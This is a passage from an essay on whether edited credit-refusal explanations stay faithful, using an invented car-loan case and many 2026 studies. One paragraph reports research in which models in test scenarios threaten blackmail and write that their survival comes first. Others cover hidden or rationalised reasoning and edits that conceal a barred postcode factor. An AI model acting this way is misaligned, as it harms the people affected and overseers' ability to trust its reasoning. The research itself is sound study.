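A notice that gives two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had the wrong figure for his credit utilisation, nothing in the notice would prompt him to check it.

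The other measures conflict on which pair to name. Comprehensiveness favours utilisation and late payments, because removing them lowers the log-odds by 7, compared with 5.5 for late payments and inquiries, the pair in the notice. Sufficiency favours the pair in the notice, which by itself keeps 5.5 of the total 9.5, while utilisation and late payments keep only 3.

Shapley values do have a good argument behind them. The single corrections in the table count the joint effect twice, so they add up to 13.5 when the whole gap is 9.5. Ranking factors by single corrections can also fail completely. Suppose a model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit, even if the penalty caused the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose replacing Shapley values with single corrections. They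 argue that a lender using Shapley values should have to explain why dividing joint effects among factors is the right way to decide what to tell an applicant.

### What it means for an edit to keep the reason

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is *incompletely specified*. People who use these measures agree that an explanation should match the model's behaviour, but that doesn't settle which claim about the behaviour the explanation makes. A lender's letter with the sentence "We refused you because of late payments" could mean that the score would have been much better without them, that they were enough for a refusal by themselves, or that they made up the largest share of the gap. One of these can be true of a refusal while another is false, and the wording doesn't show which the lender meant.

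Shanklin and colleagues argue that eight published measures of explanations each define a different quantity, so better measurement wouldn't necessarily make them agree. Somebody has to choose between them according to what the explanation is for. In support, the paper rewrites the measures in a common form, which shows that they differ in which altered inputs they compare, which model responses count in an explanation's favour, and how they combine the results.

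Others have drawn more pessimistic conclusions from the same disagreements. The paper quotes one group that considers some measures too unreliable for real use, and another that doubts whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for one type of neural network. The paper's own position seems more reasonable for lending. A lender has some freedom in choosing what its notice means and which reference applicant to use, but once it has chosen, running the model shows whether the notice is true.

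The paper considers only refusals made by a model and its threshold, without human involvement, but the argument also applies to an employee who says that her edit "keeps" the reason. She needs to say what she means by that. If she means that the refusal depended on the applicant's obligations, the bank can check by giving the model the same application with an approved applicant's loan and card payments. If the score barely changes, but falls sharply when the bank removes the transfers, the edit has replaced the reason, even if she thinks the two are closely related.

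Deleting a reason can look harmless on one test but not on another. If the man's low income was enough on its own to get him refused, a letter that gives only that reason does well on sufficiency. If the transfers were also enough on their own, the letter does badly on comprehensiveness, because correcting his income would barely change his score.

Two reasons can have matching numbers without being interchangeable. In the four-factor example, credit history and utilisation have the same Shapley value, and correcting either has the same effect. An overseer could swap one for the other in a notice without changing any of the scores. The swap would still matter to the applicant, who can pay down a credit card within weeks but can't lengthen his credit history.

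### How well the tools find the factors that count

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, to test commercial explanation tools. Seven companies applied their tools to the same credit models, and the research team added some open-source tools. The models ranged from a logistic regression, a traditional scoring method, to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The data came from a representative sample of US credit records from 2009 to 2017.

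The researchers had no list of true reasons to check the tools against. Instead, they took the inputs that a tool had named for a refused applicant, changed them in his favour and measured how far his predicted risk fell. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen inputs and with inputs closely correlated with the named ones. They also checked whether the lender would tend to refuse other people with similar values. The inputs named by some tools clearly beat the random and correlated ones, but other tools did no better than random choice.

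The gap between the best and worst tools was wider on the complex models. The better tools also disagreed with each other more on those models, but mostly over detail. A simple model might have one input for missed mortgage payments, while a complex model has separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, so two tools may pick different ones. Most of these disagreements disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs.

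Beating random choice is a weak test, and Blattner and Spiess say they can't confirm that any tool found the most important inputs. Their data provider had hidden the names of some inputs, so they couldn't test how well the findings translate into reason codes, the stage where the bank's employee makes her edit. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a later policy analysis, reports that no tool was best at every task and that lenders and others were still debating whether such tools are sufficient.

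The tools may have changed in the three years since then, but the comparison is still useful, and a lender could also apply it to edited notices. If the factors staff substituted affect the score no more than randomly chosen ones do, the edited notices no longer give the real reasons.

Some lenders may want a language model to supply the reasons instead. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, using 39,239 loans from the online lender LendingClub, each with 24 inputs. To predict default, they trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, a more complex method that combines many decision trees. They then gave 500 cases to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

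When the prompt contained the correct ranking of the inputs, the language models copied it almost perfectly. The only error in 3,000 replies was an input that counted missed payments over two months instead of two years. When the prompt gave only the application, its outcome and the predicted risk, the models had to work out the four most important inputs themselves. On average, they got between 6% and 20% right for the logistic regression and between 10% and 23% for XGBoost, compared with about 17% for picking four inputs at random. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the best averages to 52% and 38%.

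Geng and colleagues suggest that the language models relied on general ideas about credit risk. A sensible loan officer would fill in a missing reason the same way, and the result would often be plausible but wrong. Newer models may guess better, but they would still be guessing without access to the lender's model or its calculations.

The low scores partly reflect the researchers' choice of answer key, since another way of ranking the inputs could have put different ones in the top four. For the logistic regression, they multiplied each input by its coefficient, which in effect compares the applicant's values with zero rather than with those of an approved applicant. The copying test was also easier than real letter-writing, because the language models returned only a list of names and didn't have to explain anything in prose.

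### True reasons and useful advice

Arunkumar's study, the source of the public-housing example, could grade explanations exactly because the decisions came from written rules. It used seven rule systems, four for computer access and three for US benefits, each small enough to run on every possible application. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals, and a program extracted the facts that each one cited. The study then tested whether any change to those facts could reverse the refusal without changing what the person had asked for.

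When a refusal has several grounds, giving one true reason is enough only if that reason shares a changeable fact with each of the others. Arunkumar could tell from the rules alone which refusals had no such reason. In six of the seven systems, they made up at least 95% of refusals with several grounds.

When a refusal had several grounds, checking whether the stated reasons were true did not reveal which explanations would fail. Arunkumar measured how well citing a true reason predicted an explanation's success, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 for the smaller open models on refusals with one ground, but 0.49 across all 20 models on refusals with several.

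Language models acting as judges had the same difficulty when asked whether the reasons were true. Three of them gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and their ratings scored only 0.56 to 0.62 as predictors of success. When Arunkumar asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the scores were 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. An overseer who confirms that every sentence in a letter is true may therefore approve a letter that can't help the applicant. A capable overseer has a good chance of noticing the problem by considering what following the letter would achieve.

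Stronger models wrote more useful explanations. When a refusal had several grounds, the leading commercial models gave the person a possible way out in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for the smaller open models. With four or more grounds, the commercial models' average fell to 84%. Adding a sentence to the prompt asking for every rule behind the refusal raised the rate for all 14 open models that had scored below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. It also made the explanations longer, and most of the smaller models cited more irrelevant facts.

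These figures are generous, since an explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would have reversed the refusal, even if that change wasn't in the explanation. Arunkumar also had 13 models write directly to the applicant, then made exactly the changes they recommended. This reversed the refusal in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

Credit scoring is less strict than these rules, because an applicant can often make up for a weakness in one area with a strength in another. But many lenders also have fixed rules, such as one against a recent bankruptcy, and an applicant can fail both the score and a fixed rule. Even when a lender uses only a score, an applicant who falls far short of the cutoff may fix the one factor named in the rejection letter and still not get the loan.

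## Which edits correct the record, and which hide the decision?

An invented loan application makes edits easier to compare, because its arithmetic shows the real reason for the refusal. A woman applies for a car loan. The lender's model compares her with an approved reference applicant, whose risk score is 0, and she differs in four ways.

| Factor | Effect on her risk score |
|---|---|
| Postcode | +1.2 |
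| Card utilisation | +0.5 |
| Short credit history | +0.3 |
| Income | −0.2 |
| Total | 1.8 |

The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.8, so it refuses her. The effects add together, and removing a factor means giving her the reference applicant's value for it. Without the postcode, she would have scored 0.6 and got the loan.

The draft output gives her postcode as the reason. The lender's own policy bars judging people by their neighbourhood, so postcode isn't on the list of approved reasons, but nobody removed it from the model's inputs. The draft fails the check, and an employee replaces the postcode with high card utilisation and a short credit history.

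Both of those factors raised her score, but if she had matched the reference applicant on both, she would still have scored 1.0 and the lender would still have refused her. Together the two factors come to exactly 0.8, which wasn't enough for a refusal by itself.

The employee could have handled the case in several other ways.

| What the overseer does | In this case | Does the record give the real reason? |
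|---|---|---|
| Rewords a true reason | "Postcode" becomes "the area where you live" | Yes, if readers would still understand it as the postcode |
| Replaces a reason the model did not use with one it did | The draft blames her occupation, which the model never sees, and the employee puts in a factor that raised her score | Only if he puts in the postcode |
| Replaces a true but unlisted reason | The postcode becomes utilisation and credit history | No |
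| Asks the model for new reasons until they pass | The model tries other reasons until the check accepts them | No, because the main reason can't pass |
| Decides again without the barred factor | She scores 0.6, and the lender approves the loan | Yes, because the record now describes a new decision |
| Refuses her on a ground of his own | Her stated employer has no record of her | Only if the record gives that ground |

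### Rewording and replacing reasons

Rewording is harmless if the new words refer to the same factor, as "the area where you live" does. "Residence" is vaguer because it could also mean how long she has lived there. "Local economic conditions" replaces the factor with a theory of why it predicts default. The lender could test a new phrase by showing it to a second employee along with the model's inputs and asking which input it describes.

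Suppose instead that the draft had given her occupation as the reason. The check would have correctly failed it, because the model doesn't use occupation. An employee who replaced occupation with card utilisation would have removed a false statement, but the letter would still have left out her postcode. For an applicant whose main factors were all on the list, the same kind of edit would have corrected the record completely.

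An overseer can make such corrections reliably only if he has something to check the draft against. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) had one language model write an explanation from the computed importance of each input. A second language model checked the explanation against those figures and sent faulty ones back with a description of the fault. In one of their sample prompts, about a model that predicts income, the faults listed are that the explanation ranked working hours second instead of first and left out race, so the repair would put a sensitive factor back into the explanation.

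The researchers tried this on 65 faulty explanations, 30 of which contained deliberately planted errors, and allowed up to ten rounds of rewriting. Three of the four pairs of models ended with 63 accepted explanations, and the fourth with 64. The second model decided which explanations to accept, so these counts include any whose errors it missed. For three of the five prediction models in the study, the importance figures described the model's behaviour in general, so an explanation could match them perfectly and still be wrong about one applicant.

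Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, used a similar method on podcast scripts that language models write from a source document. A classifier flags statements that the document doesn't support, and the writing model rewrites them using only facts from the document. In their opening example, a script about a 2017 research paper mentions ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. The claim is true, but the paper couldn't have contained it. The substituted reasons in the loan letter have a similar fault, because the woman's card utilisation is high but isn't why the lender refused her.

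An employee can mislead by choosing among true statements. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that a decision often has several valid explanations, so whoever provides them can pick the one that suits their interests. Researchers use the term *fairwashing* for manipulating explanations to make a model look fairer than it is. The employee may not have intended this, but his edit has that effect, because the letter makes the lender appear to judge people by how they handle credit.

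The applicant could pay off her cards, wait a few years and be refused again. Among Arunkumar's refusals with several grounds, changing the facts cited in the explanation could have reversed 49% of those where the explanation gave one ground in full, and 75% where it gave two or more.

The list check rejects both the draft about occupation and the draft about postcode, but they need different remedies. The occupation draft gives a wrong explanation, while the postcode draft correctly explains a decision that breaks the lender's policy. An employee whose only task is to get the text through the check will treat the postcode problem as a fault in the wording.

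### Asking until the reasons pass

*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a system that automates this kind of repair for texts in general. A language model scores a text for legal compliance on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.8 or lower, the model rewrites the text, using the current version and an explanation of why it failed. After three unsuccessful rewrites, the system refers the case to a person.

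Each rewrite starts from the previous version, so if the first one dropped the postcode, later ones would have nothing to restore it from. The researchers tested only the scoring step, in which the model correctly sorted 15 invented government statements into compliant and non-compliant. They left the question of whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning for later work.

Asking again can't produce an accurate letter for the car-loan applicant. Her postcode is the main reason for the decision but isn't on the list, so any set of reasons that passes must leave it out. More attempts only raise the chance of getting an inaccurate letter that passes.

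A model that writes reasons for a settled decision also works differently from one that is still deciding. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave a small Qwen model questions together with finished answers and asked it for reasoning that led from one to the other. They measured how heavily the answer steered the writing:

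answer's influence = average over all words of (uncertainty about the next word without the answer − uncertainty with the answer)

A large difference means the model was relying on the answer as it wrote. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the number of words the reasoning shared with the answer, but it increased the answer's influence on the writing. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of something and so have to keep it in mind. Having the model draft an outline of abstract steps first worked better.

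The result may not carry over exactly, because their experiment hid an answer and the lender's check bars a reason. But it suggests that an instruction such as "do not mention the postcode" could remove the word while the model still relies on the postcode.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) documents a case in which a language model's explanation of a credit-risk prediction did not match the computed contributions of the factors. It recommends a different response, which is to check explanations automatically against those contributions and use a fixed template when one fails. One case can't show how often such failures happen, but the remedy suits the car loan. A template would print the largest factor, the postcode. That letter would still fail the list check, and the lender would have to look at the decision itself.

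### Deciding again

When the lender reruns the application without the postcode, the applicant scores 0.6 and gets her loan. The lender no longer has a refusal to explain, but it would need to keep the first result to know how often this happens.

A second decision can also be a refusal. Suppose her card utilisation had added 0.9 instead of 0.5. Without the postcode she would have scored 1.0, and the lender would have refused her because of her utilisation and short history. The letter could then use the same words the employee put into the first letter, and this time they would be true.

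Removing the postcode may not remove its influence, because other inputs, such as the branch where she applied, can carry much of the same information. The lender would have to test for that. It would also have to rerun more than the cases that failed the check. Some applicants will have been refused only because their postcodes pushed their scores above the cutoff, but their drafts will pass because they mention other factors. If the lender reruns only the failures, those applicants will stay refused because of where they live.

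An overseer can also make his own decision. For example, the rerun might approve the woman's loan, but the employee might refuse it after phoning her stated employer and learning that it has never heard of her. The record should then give what he learned as the reason for the refusal.

The harder case is an employee who replaces the postcode with card utilisation and says he would have refused her for that anyway. If he was free to approve her and actually weighed her utilisation, the record is accurate. If he had no power to approve her, he made no decision, and the record hides the model's reason. The letter is the same either way, but the lender could check whether he usually lets the model's approvals stand for people with similar utilisation and credit history. If he does, his explanation is hard to believe.

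### How a better average can hide every problem case

Suppose the lender reviews 100 refusals, again with invented numbers. Sixty drafts pass the list check, and 54 of those give the real reasons. The other six give wrong reasons, such as low income when income counted in the applicant's favour. Forty drafts fail. Of these, 25 cite factors the model didn't use, and employees replace them with the real reasons, which are on the list. The other 15 correctly cite a barred factor, such as postcode, and employees overwrite it.

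| Drafts | Number | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, with the real reasons | 54 | Compliant and faithful | Unchanged |
| Pass, with false reasons | 6 | Compliant but unfaithful | Unchanged |
| Fail, with factors the model didn't use | 25 | Neither | Compliant and faithful |
| Fail, with a barred factor the model did use | 15 | Faithful but not compliant | Compliant but unfaithful |

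Repair raises compliance from 60 to 100 and the number of faithful records from 69 (54 + 15) to 79 (54 + 25), so the records are more accurate on average. But it also removes all 15 records that showed the model using a barred factor, and the model still uses that factor. The final records never mention "postcode", so a manager could not discover this from the totals or by searching the records for that word.

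Compliance would have risen by the same amount however the 40 failed drafts were divided between false reasons and true but barred ones. If 10 had named unused factors and 30 had truthfully named a barred one, compliance would still have risen from 60 to 100, but faithful records would have fallen from 84 to 64. The change in faithful records is the number of false reasons corrected minus the number of true ones overwritten, so the lender has to count the two separately.

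Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, found this pattern in an experiment, though in decisions rather than explanations. They studied how language models choose between using an outside tool, asking for more information, answering directly and declining. They then altered the models' internal activity to correct wrong choices. In the small model Phi-3.5-mini, one intervention produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions. It acted on 93 decisions that were already right and made 52 of them wrong, so it must have corrected 107 wrong ones.

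Li and Li report damage as a share of all the decisions that were right beforehand and as a share of the right ones that the intervention touched. In the loan example, repair spoiled 15 of the 69 faithful drafts, which is 22% by the first measure. The second measure gives 100%, because those 15 were the only faithful drafts that repair touched.

### Edits made before the answer

In the car-loan case, the employee edited the reasons after the model had decided. When a language model makes the decision, an overseer can also edit its chain of thought before it answers. The model generates each word based on all the text so far, so this edit can change the decision. Editing the reasoning after the model has answered changes only the record.

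Suppose a language model is assessing the woman's application and writes that her postcode has a high default rate. A program deletes the sentence and lets the model continue. The model may then approve her, or it may still refuse her. If it refuses her, the edited reasoning no longer contains the only sign that the postcode might have mattered.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* that editing a model's reasoning can strongly affect its answer. They asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then added an instruction to leave him out to the model's reasoning, with either a mild justification or an absurd one about hating humans. Across 50 such questions, the expected name appeared 56 to 93 percentage points less often.

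When the researchers asked why the name was missing, the models often gave unrelated reasons, such as making the list more diverse. They cited the absurd justification in only 1% to 18% of cases, depending on the model, and the mild one in 14% to 71%. If an overseer edits a model's reasoning and then asks the model to explain its decision, the explanation may therefore leave out the edit.

Other edits have much less effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied test scenarios in which models threaten to reveal private information. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into the reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or contexts barely changed how often the models made threats. The researchers also had the model rewrite its own reasoning from a chosen point until it produced a sentence with the intended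 meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and for some meanings they eliminated the threats.

The two studies probably differ because Hao and colleagues inserted a direct order about a low-stakes list, while Macar and colleagues added considerations to an argument already under way. A lender can't assume that deleting or adding a sentence will have the same effect as it did in either study.

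The most alarming sentences in a model's reasoning may have the least effect on what it does. In the same scenarios, some models wrote that their own survival came first. Macar and colleagues found that these sentences were easy to remove and had almost no effect on whether the model went on to threaten blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect, but the models tended to write them again after the researchers removed them. Similarly, if a program deletes one sentence about a postcode, the model may return to the idea a few lines later in different words.

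In some cases the model has settled on its answer before the overseer makes the edit. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still reasoning. On questions that mostly require recall, the classifiers could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before another model could tell it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, predictions from the internal activity and from the text improved at closer to the same pace, especially for DeepSeek-R1. An edit halfway through the reasoning can therefore come after the model has in effect decided, even if the answer hasn't yet appeared in the text.

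Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, found a similar divide by reversing the first step of a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of scientific ones, but in only 20% of mathematical ones. The results come from just 30 chains of thought by GPT-4o, an old model. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) predicts that when researchers push a model internally towards a wrong answer, its reasoning will contain either false premises that support the answer or true premises that don't imply it.

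An edit to the reasoning also can't delete a factor that the reasoning never mentions. According to *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), five models that judged loan applications favoured women, but their reasoning didn't mention this. An applicant's formal tone or command of the language also influenced some of the models.

Macar and colleagues studied such a factor in hiring by giving a small model the same CVs under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. The names changed how often the model wrote certain kinds of sentence, and these differences accounted for an average of about 78% of the effect of ethnicity and gender on its decisions. A program that searched the reasoning for mentions of race would have found almost nothing to delete.

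In another experiment, the researchers collected reasoning that a model had written after seeing a misleading hint but that never mentioned the hint. They pasted this reasoning into a new prompt without the hint. The more of it they pasted, the more often the model gave the wrong answer the hint had suggested. A lender that wants a language model to decide again without the postcode should therefore remove the postcode from the application and have the model reason from scratch. If the lender only deletes the postcode from the old reasoning, the remaining sentences may still lead to the same refusal.

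Repair can also make reasoning look better while changing the answers very little. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds unsupported steps in a model's reasoning and corrects them before the model acts. On questions that require facts from several documents, 81% of the chains of thought had no detectable faults with repair, compared with 34% without it. The share of exactly correct answers was 43.7% with repair and 44.0% without.

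Yuan and colleagues call a step faithful if the available evidence supports it, but a supported step did not necessarily produce the answer. They also scored the repaired reasoning with the same kind of audit that guided the repairs, so the scores were almost certain to improve somewhat. Accuracy may have stayed flat because most of the faults had no effect on the answers, or because repair fixed some answers and spoiled others. A lender using such a system would need to compare individual decisions with and without the edits, running each case several times because a language model's answers vary.

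Lenders can't rely on the model to report that someone has edited its reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on reasoning that the researchers had altered in half of the cases. When warned that the reasoning might have been altered, the models did at best modestly better than guessing, and often no better, including when the second half of the reasoning was missing. Without a warning, they performed at chance. The strongest commercial models might do better, but the researchers couldn't test them because the developers don't let outsiders insert reasoning.

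### When repair is worth having

Repair benefits the 25 people in the invented review by giving them the true reasons for their refusals instead of false ones. Such errors are common when language models write explanations. Even the most accurate writing model that Mermigkis and colleagues tested made mistakes in 209 of 940 explanations, and the best reviewing model caught most of those mistakes.

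The writing models also made the explanations easier to read. On a standard scale, the raw figures and descriptions required about 22 years of schooling to understand, and the best model's explanations required about 13. The researchers estimated that writing, checking and correcting an explanation would take around three minutes. An applicant might wait days for an employee to do the same.

Consistent wording helps people who read many records. If three employees call the same factor "area," "location" and "neighbourhood," the lender will struggle to count how often it leads to a refusal. A standard phrase solves this, as long as employees use it only for that factor.

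These benefits depend on the overseer having the factors computed for each case, so that he can check the reasons in the draft. The list also needs an entry for every factor the model can use, including any the lender would be embarrassed to see in a letter. When a draft truthfully names a barred factor, the overseer must be able to send the case back for a new decision.

With those arrangements, employees would still correct the 25 false drafts in the invented review. They would send the other 15 failures back, and each would end in an approval or a refusal with reasons from the new decision. This would require 15 more decisions, but the lender would have accurate records in 94 of the 100 cases instead of 79. The six drafts that passed with false reasons would still be wrong, because the check would not prompt anyone to look at them.

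## What do checks on the text catch, and what do they miss?

Six of the invented lender's hundred drafts gave false reasons but still passed the list check. A lender that has computed how much each factor contributed to the score can check better by comparing the written explanation with those contributions.

### Comparing the text with the computed factors

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* sets out three such tests, all simple enough for a program to run on every explanation:

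- *Membership*: every factor in the text must be among those the language model received.
- *Direction*: if the text claims that a factor raised the risk, its computed contribution must have raised it too, and likewise for factors that lowered it.
- *Coverage*: the text must name the factor with the largest contribution.

The paper applied them to one explanation from a credit-risk system built on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. The scoring model gave a 94% chance of default to a 34-year-old tenant who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The system then estimated each factor's contribution with SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's scores for slightly altered applications. It averaged the results, and Phi-2, a small language model from 2023, put the four main factors into words.

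Phi-2's explanation read well but failed all three tests. It said the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing had raised the estimated risk, when all three had lowered it. Age was not among the four factors in the prompt. The explanation also left out the size of the loan, which contributed by far the most. The prompt stated each factor's direction, so Phi-2 had that information. The paper suggests that the model's general associations about credit overrode the prompt, but doesn't test this. One case can't give a failure rate, and current language models are much more capable than Phi-2.

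The same tests would catch the repaired letter about the car loan. Card utilisation and a short credit history both raised the woman's score, so the letter passes on membership and direction. It fails on coverage because it omits her postcode, but only if the lender runs the test against the full set of factors. If a program first removed the postcode because lender policy bars it, utilisation would become the largest remaining factor and the letter would pass all three tests.

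*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* calls the tests "necessary conditions, not sufficient ones." It gives little argument for this beyond the point that an explanation can't be more faithful than the contributions it summarises. Those contributions can be unreliable. In the paper's measurements, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors but ranked them differently, and LIME's top factor came eleventh under SHAP. An explanation could therefore pass the coverage test with one method and fail it with the other. The four factors in each prompt also made up only about 72% of the total contributions on average, so even a perfect summary of them would leave out more than a quarter of the total.

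An explanation can pass all three tests and still leave an applicant unaware of a mistake in his file. The scoring model gave almost no direct weight to earlier defaults because it relied on the lender's own loan grade, which already reflected them. A letter that cited the grade would pass, but it would give an applicant whose file wrongly showed a default no reason to look for the error.

### Repairing explanations until they pass

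In *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning*, Pan, Meng and Suk (2026) built this kind of check into a system for advising school students. A statistical model estimates how much an advanced mathematics course would raise a student's chance of going to a four-year college. It then splits the estimate into an average effect, contributions from the student's circumstances and an unexplained remainder. For one student, the average effect was 0.229. Attending a private school lowered the estimate by 0.046, a less advantaged family background raised it by 0.038, and a few other items brought the total to 0.215.

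A language model turns these figures into a paragraph, and a program checks that the contributions add up to the estimate, that the paragraph gives the value and contribution of every factor it cites, and that every number comes from the calculation. The system repairs failing paragraphs until they pass. Pan and colleagues trained a much smaller language model on about 7,300 approved paragraphs, and it learned to produce the estimate, the contributions and the paragraph from a student's details alone.

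They then tested the small model on 1,834 other students, with no repairs, and 98.8% of its paragraphs passed. The failures were mostly slips, such as writing "raises" when a small contribution was negative. But the small model's top factor matched the statistical model's for only 80.6% of students. So for at least 18% of students, the paragraph passed even though it led with a different factor from the statistical model's.

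The small model makes its own estimates, so its reasons may differ from the original's without being wrong. The check can't show whether they are right, because it compares the paragraph with contributions that the small model itself wrote down, and nobody measured those inside the model. A pass shows that two parts of the same output agree.

The models also gave different recommendations, with the statistical model advising 34 of the 1,834 students against the course and the small model advising everyone to take it. Real data can't show which model was right about those 34, so Pan and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true effect for each person. In one simulation, the treatment helped about 97% of people. The small model's explanations passed the check 99.8% of the time, but it recommended the treatment to everyone the treatment would clearly harm. The statistical model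 had already made the same mistake for about 93% of those people, and the small model described the mistaken estimates in consistent, confident prose.

A refused borrower can use an accurate account of a bad decision to contest the refusal. But an overseer would be wrong to treat an explanation that passes the checks as evidence that the decision was sound. The simulation ran only five times and its subject was education, so the rates don't carry over to lending.

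### Which questions a program can settle

A program can count the reasons in a refusal letter, but deciding whether they are specific enough for Regulation B takes judgment and is harder to automate. When an organisation automates its checks, somebody has to sort the requirements into those a program can check and those that need judgment. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether language models can do this sorting.

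Four models labelled 832 conditions taken from rules and instructions. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but at least one model disagreed with the others on 61% of the 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance by FINRA, which regulates US brokers. A single rule can mix the two kinds of condition. In one of Rhodes's examples, a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but somebody has to judge whether a conflict is material.

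On the rules of a credit agent already in use, the models tended to make the same mistake. Each model misclassified between 29% and 71% of the conditions that needed judgment as ones a fixed program could settle. These rates are rough because there were only 24 such conditions and a language model wrote the answer key. Most of the models are also old, although a newer one that Rhodes added later made the mistake more often, at 92%. The direction of the error matters because an organisation that hands a judgment to a program will not send it to a reviewer afterwards.

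Rhodes proposes accepting an automated check only if it reads fields that the agent can't write and its result changes when the relevant facts change. The bank's list check meets neither condition, because it reads a reason that the model or an employee wrote and returns the same result whatever the application contains.

### How well reviewers judge

Language models can do some compliance work well. For *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) built a prototype at the Austrian bank Erste Bank that checks company loan paperwork against the bank's lending policy. Claude Opus 4.8 first extracted 36 rules from the policy, then checked each of 11 real applications against every rule, for a total of 396 checks.

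Bank staff already knew of 13 policy exceptions (permitted departures that they must document) in these applications. The system flagged 11. In one of the two misses, it detected the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned the exception. In the other, it couldn't determine whether some listed conditions belonged to the new loan or an earlier one. It also found problems that staff had overlooked, including missing collateral.

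Voboril reports that the system flagged too much rather than too little, but gives no false-alarm rate because an expert reviewed only selected findings. Thirteen known exceptions are also too few for a reliable detection rate. The system's question was easier than the one a refusal letter raises, because it only had to compare the documents and policy it was given and did not have to work out why anyone had made a decision.

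Reviewers often see an account of how the first model reached its answer as well as the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a thorough-sounding account makes reviewers more likely to approve bad work. It used five language models as overseers and found close to the opposite.

Each of their 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several requirements, such as a low price and good service. The overseer saw the candidates, some customer reviews and a recommendation, which was either right or broke exactly one requirement. The researchers varied only the account that came with the recommendation and whether each review was labeled with the restaurant it described. This gave 4,551 usable judgments. The results without labels, averaged over the five overseers, were as follows.

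| Account shown to the overseer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% |
| Detailed check of each requirement | 100% | 60% |
| The same, plus a claim to have rechecked one requirement | 100% | 60% |

When a recommendation was wrong, the added claim in the last row was false, because it concerned the requirement that the restaurant didn't meet. The overseers still caught the error, but longer accounts made them reject more correct work.

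Chen and colleagues separate two things that an accuracy score mixes together. Write H for the share of wrong recommendations that the overseer rejects, F for the share of correct ones it rejects, and z for the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

- sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), which measures how well the overseer tells wrong work from correct work
- criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], which measures how readily it rejects, with lower values meaning more readily

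The overseers could tell good from bad about as well in the last row of the table as in the first (d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68), but they had become stricter (c fell from −0.94 to −1.58).

The missing labels were part of the cause. In about 60% of the wrong rejections without labels, the overseer objected that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated that objection, but three of the five overseers still rejected more correct work as the accounts grew longer. The other two, both Claude Opus models, changed little. Among the three, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next had its rejection rate for correct work rise from 25% to 65% with labels and from 58% to 96% without them. Its stated confidence was almost the same when it rejected correct work as when it accepted it, so nobody could have used the confidence score to find the mistakes.

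If a lender's overseer wrongly rejects a draft that gives the true reason for a decision, and the draft then goes to an employee or program for repair, they may replace that reason with a false one. The lender could measure how often the overseer wrongly rejects drafts by mixing in some that it has already verified and counting the rejections among them.

The study can't show how overseers handle a well-hidden error, because the review that exposed each wrong recommendation was always on the screen. A person checking a refusal letter usually sees no such evidence. A false reason like "excessive obligations" may fit everything in the file, and only the scoring model's behaviour would show that it is false.

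### When a reviewer may overrule

The damage a poor reviewer does depends on what the organisation lets it change. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, gave language models made-up decisions with seven options each. The models had to rule out options that broke a limit protecting one member of a group, then choose the remaining option that suited the group best overall. The same model, in a second role as reviewer, received a proposal and recommended an option.

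Ali applied two rules to the same recommendations. Under broad authority, the reviewer's recommendation always became the decision. Under what Ali calls an *evidence gate*, it became the decision only if the reviewer supplied figures showing that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement did not. A program checked those figures against the task.

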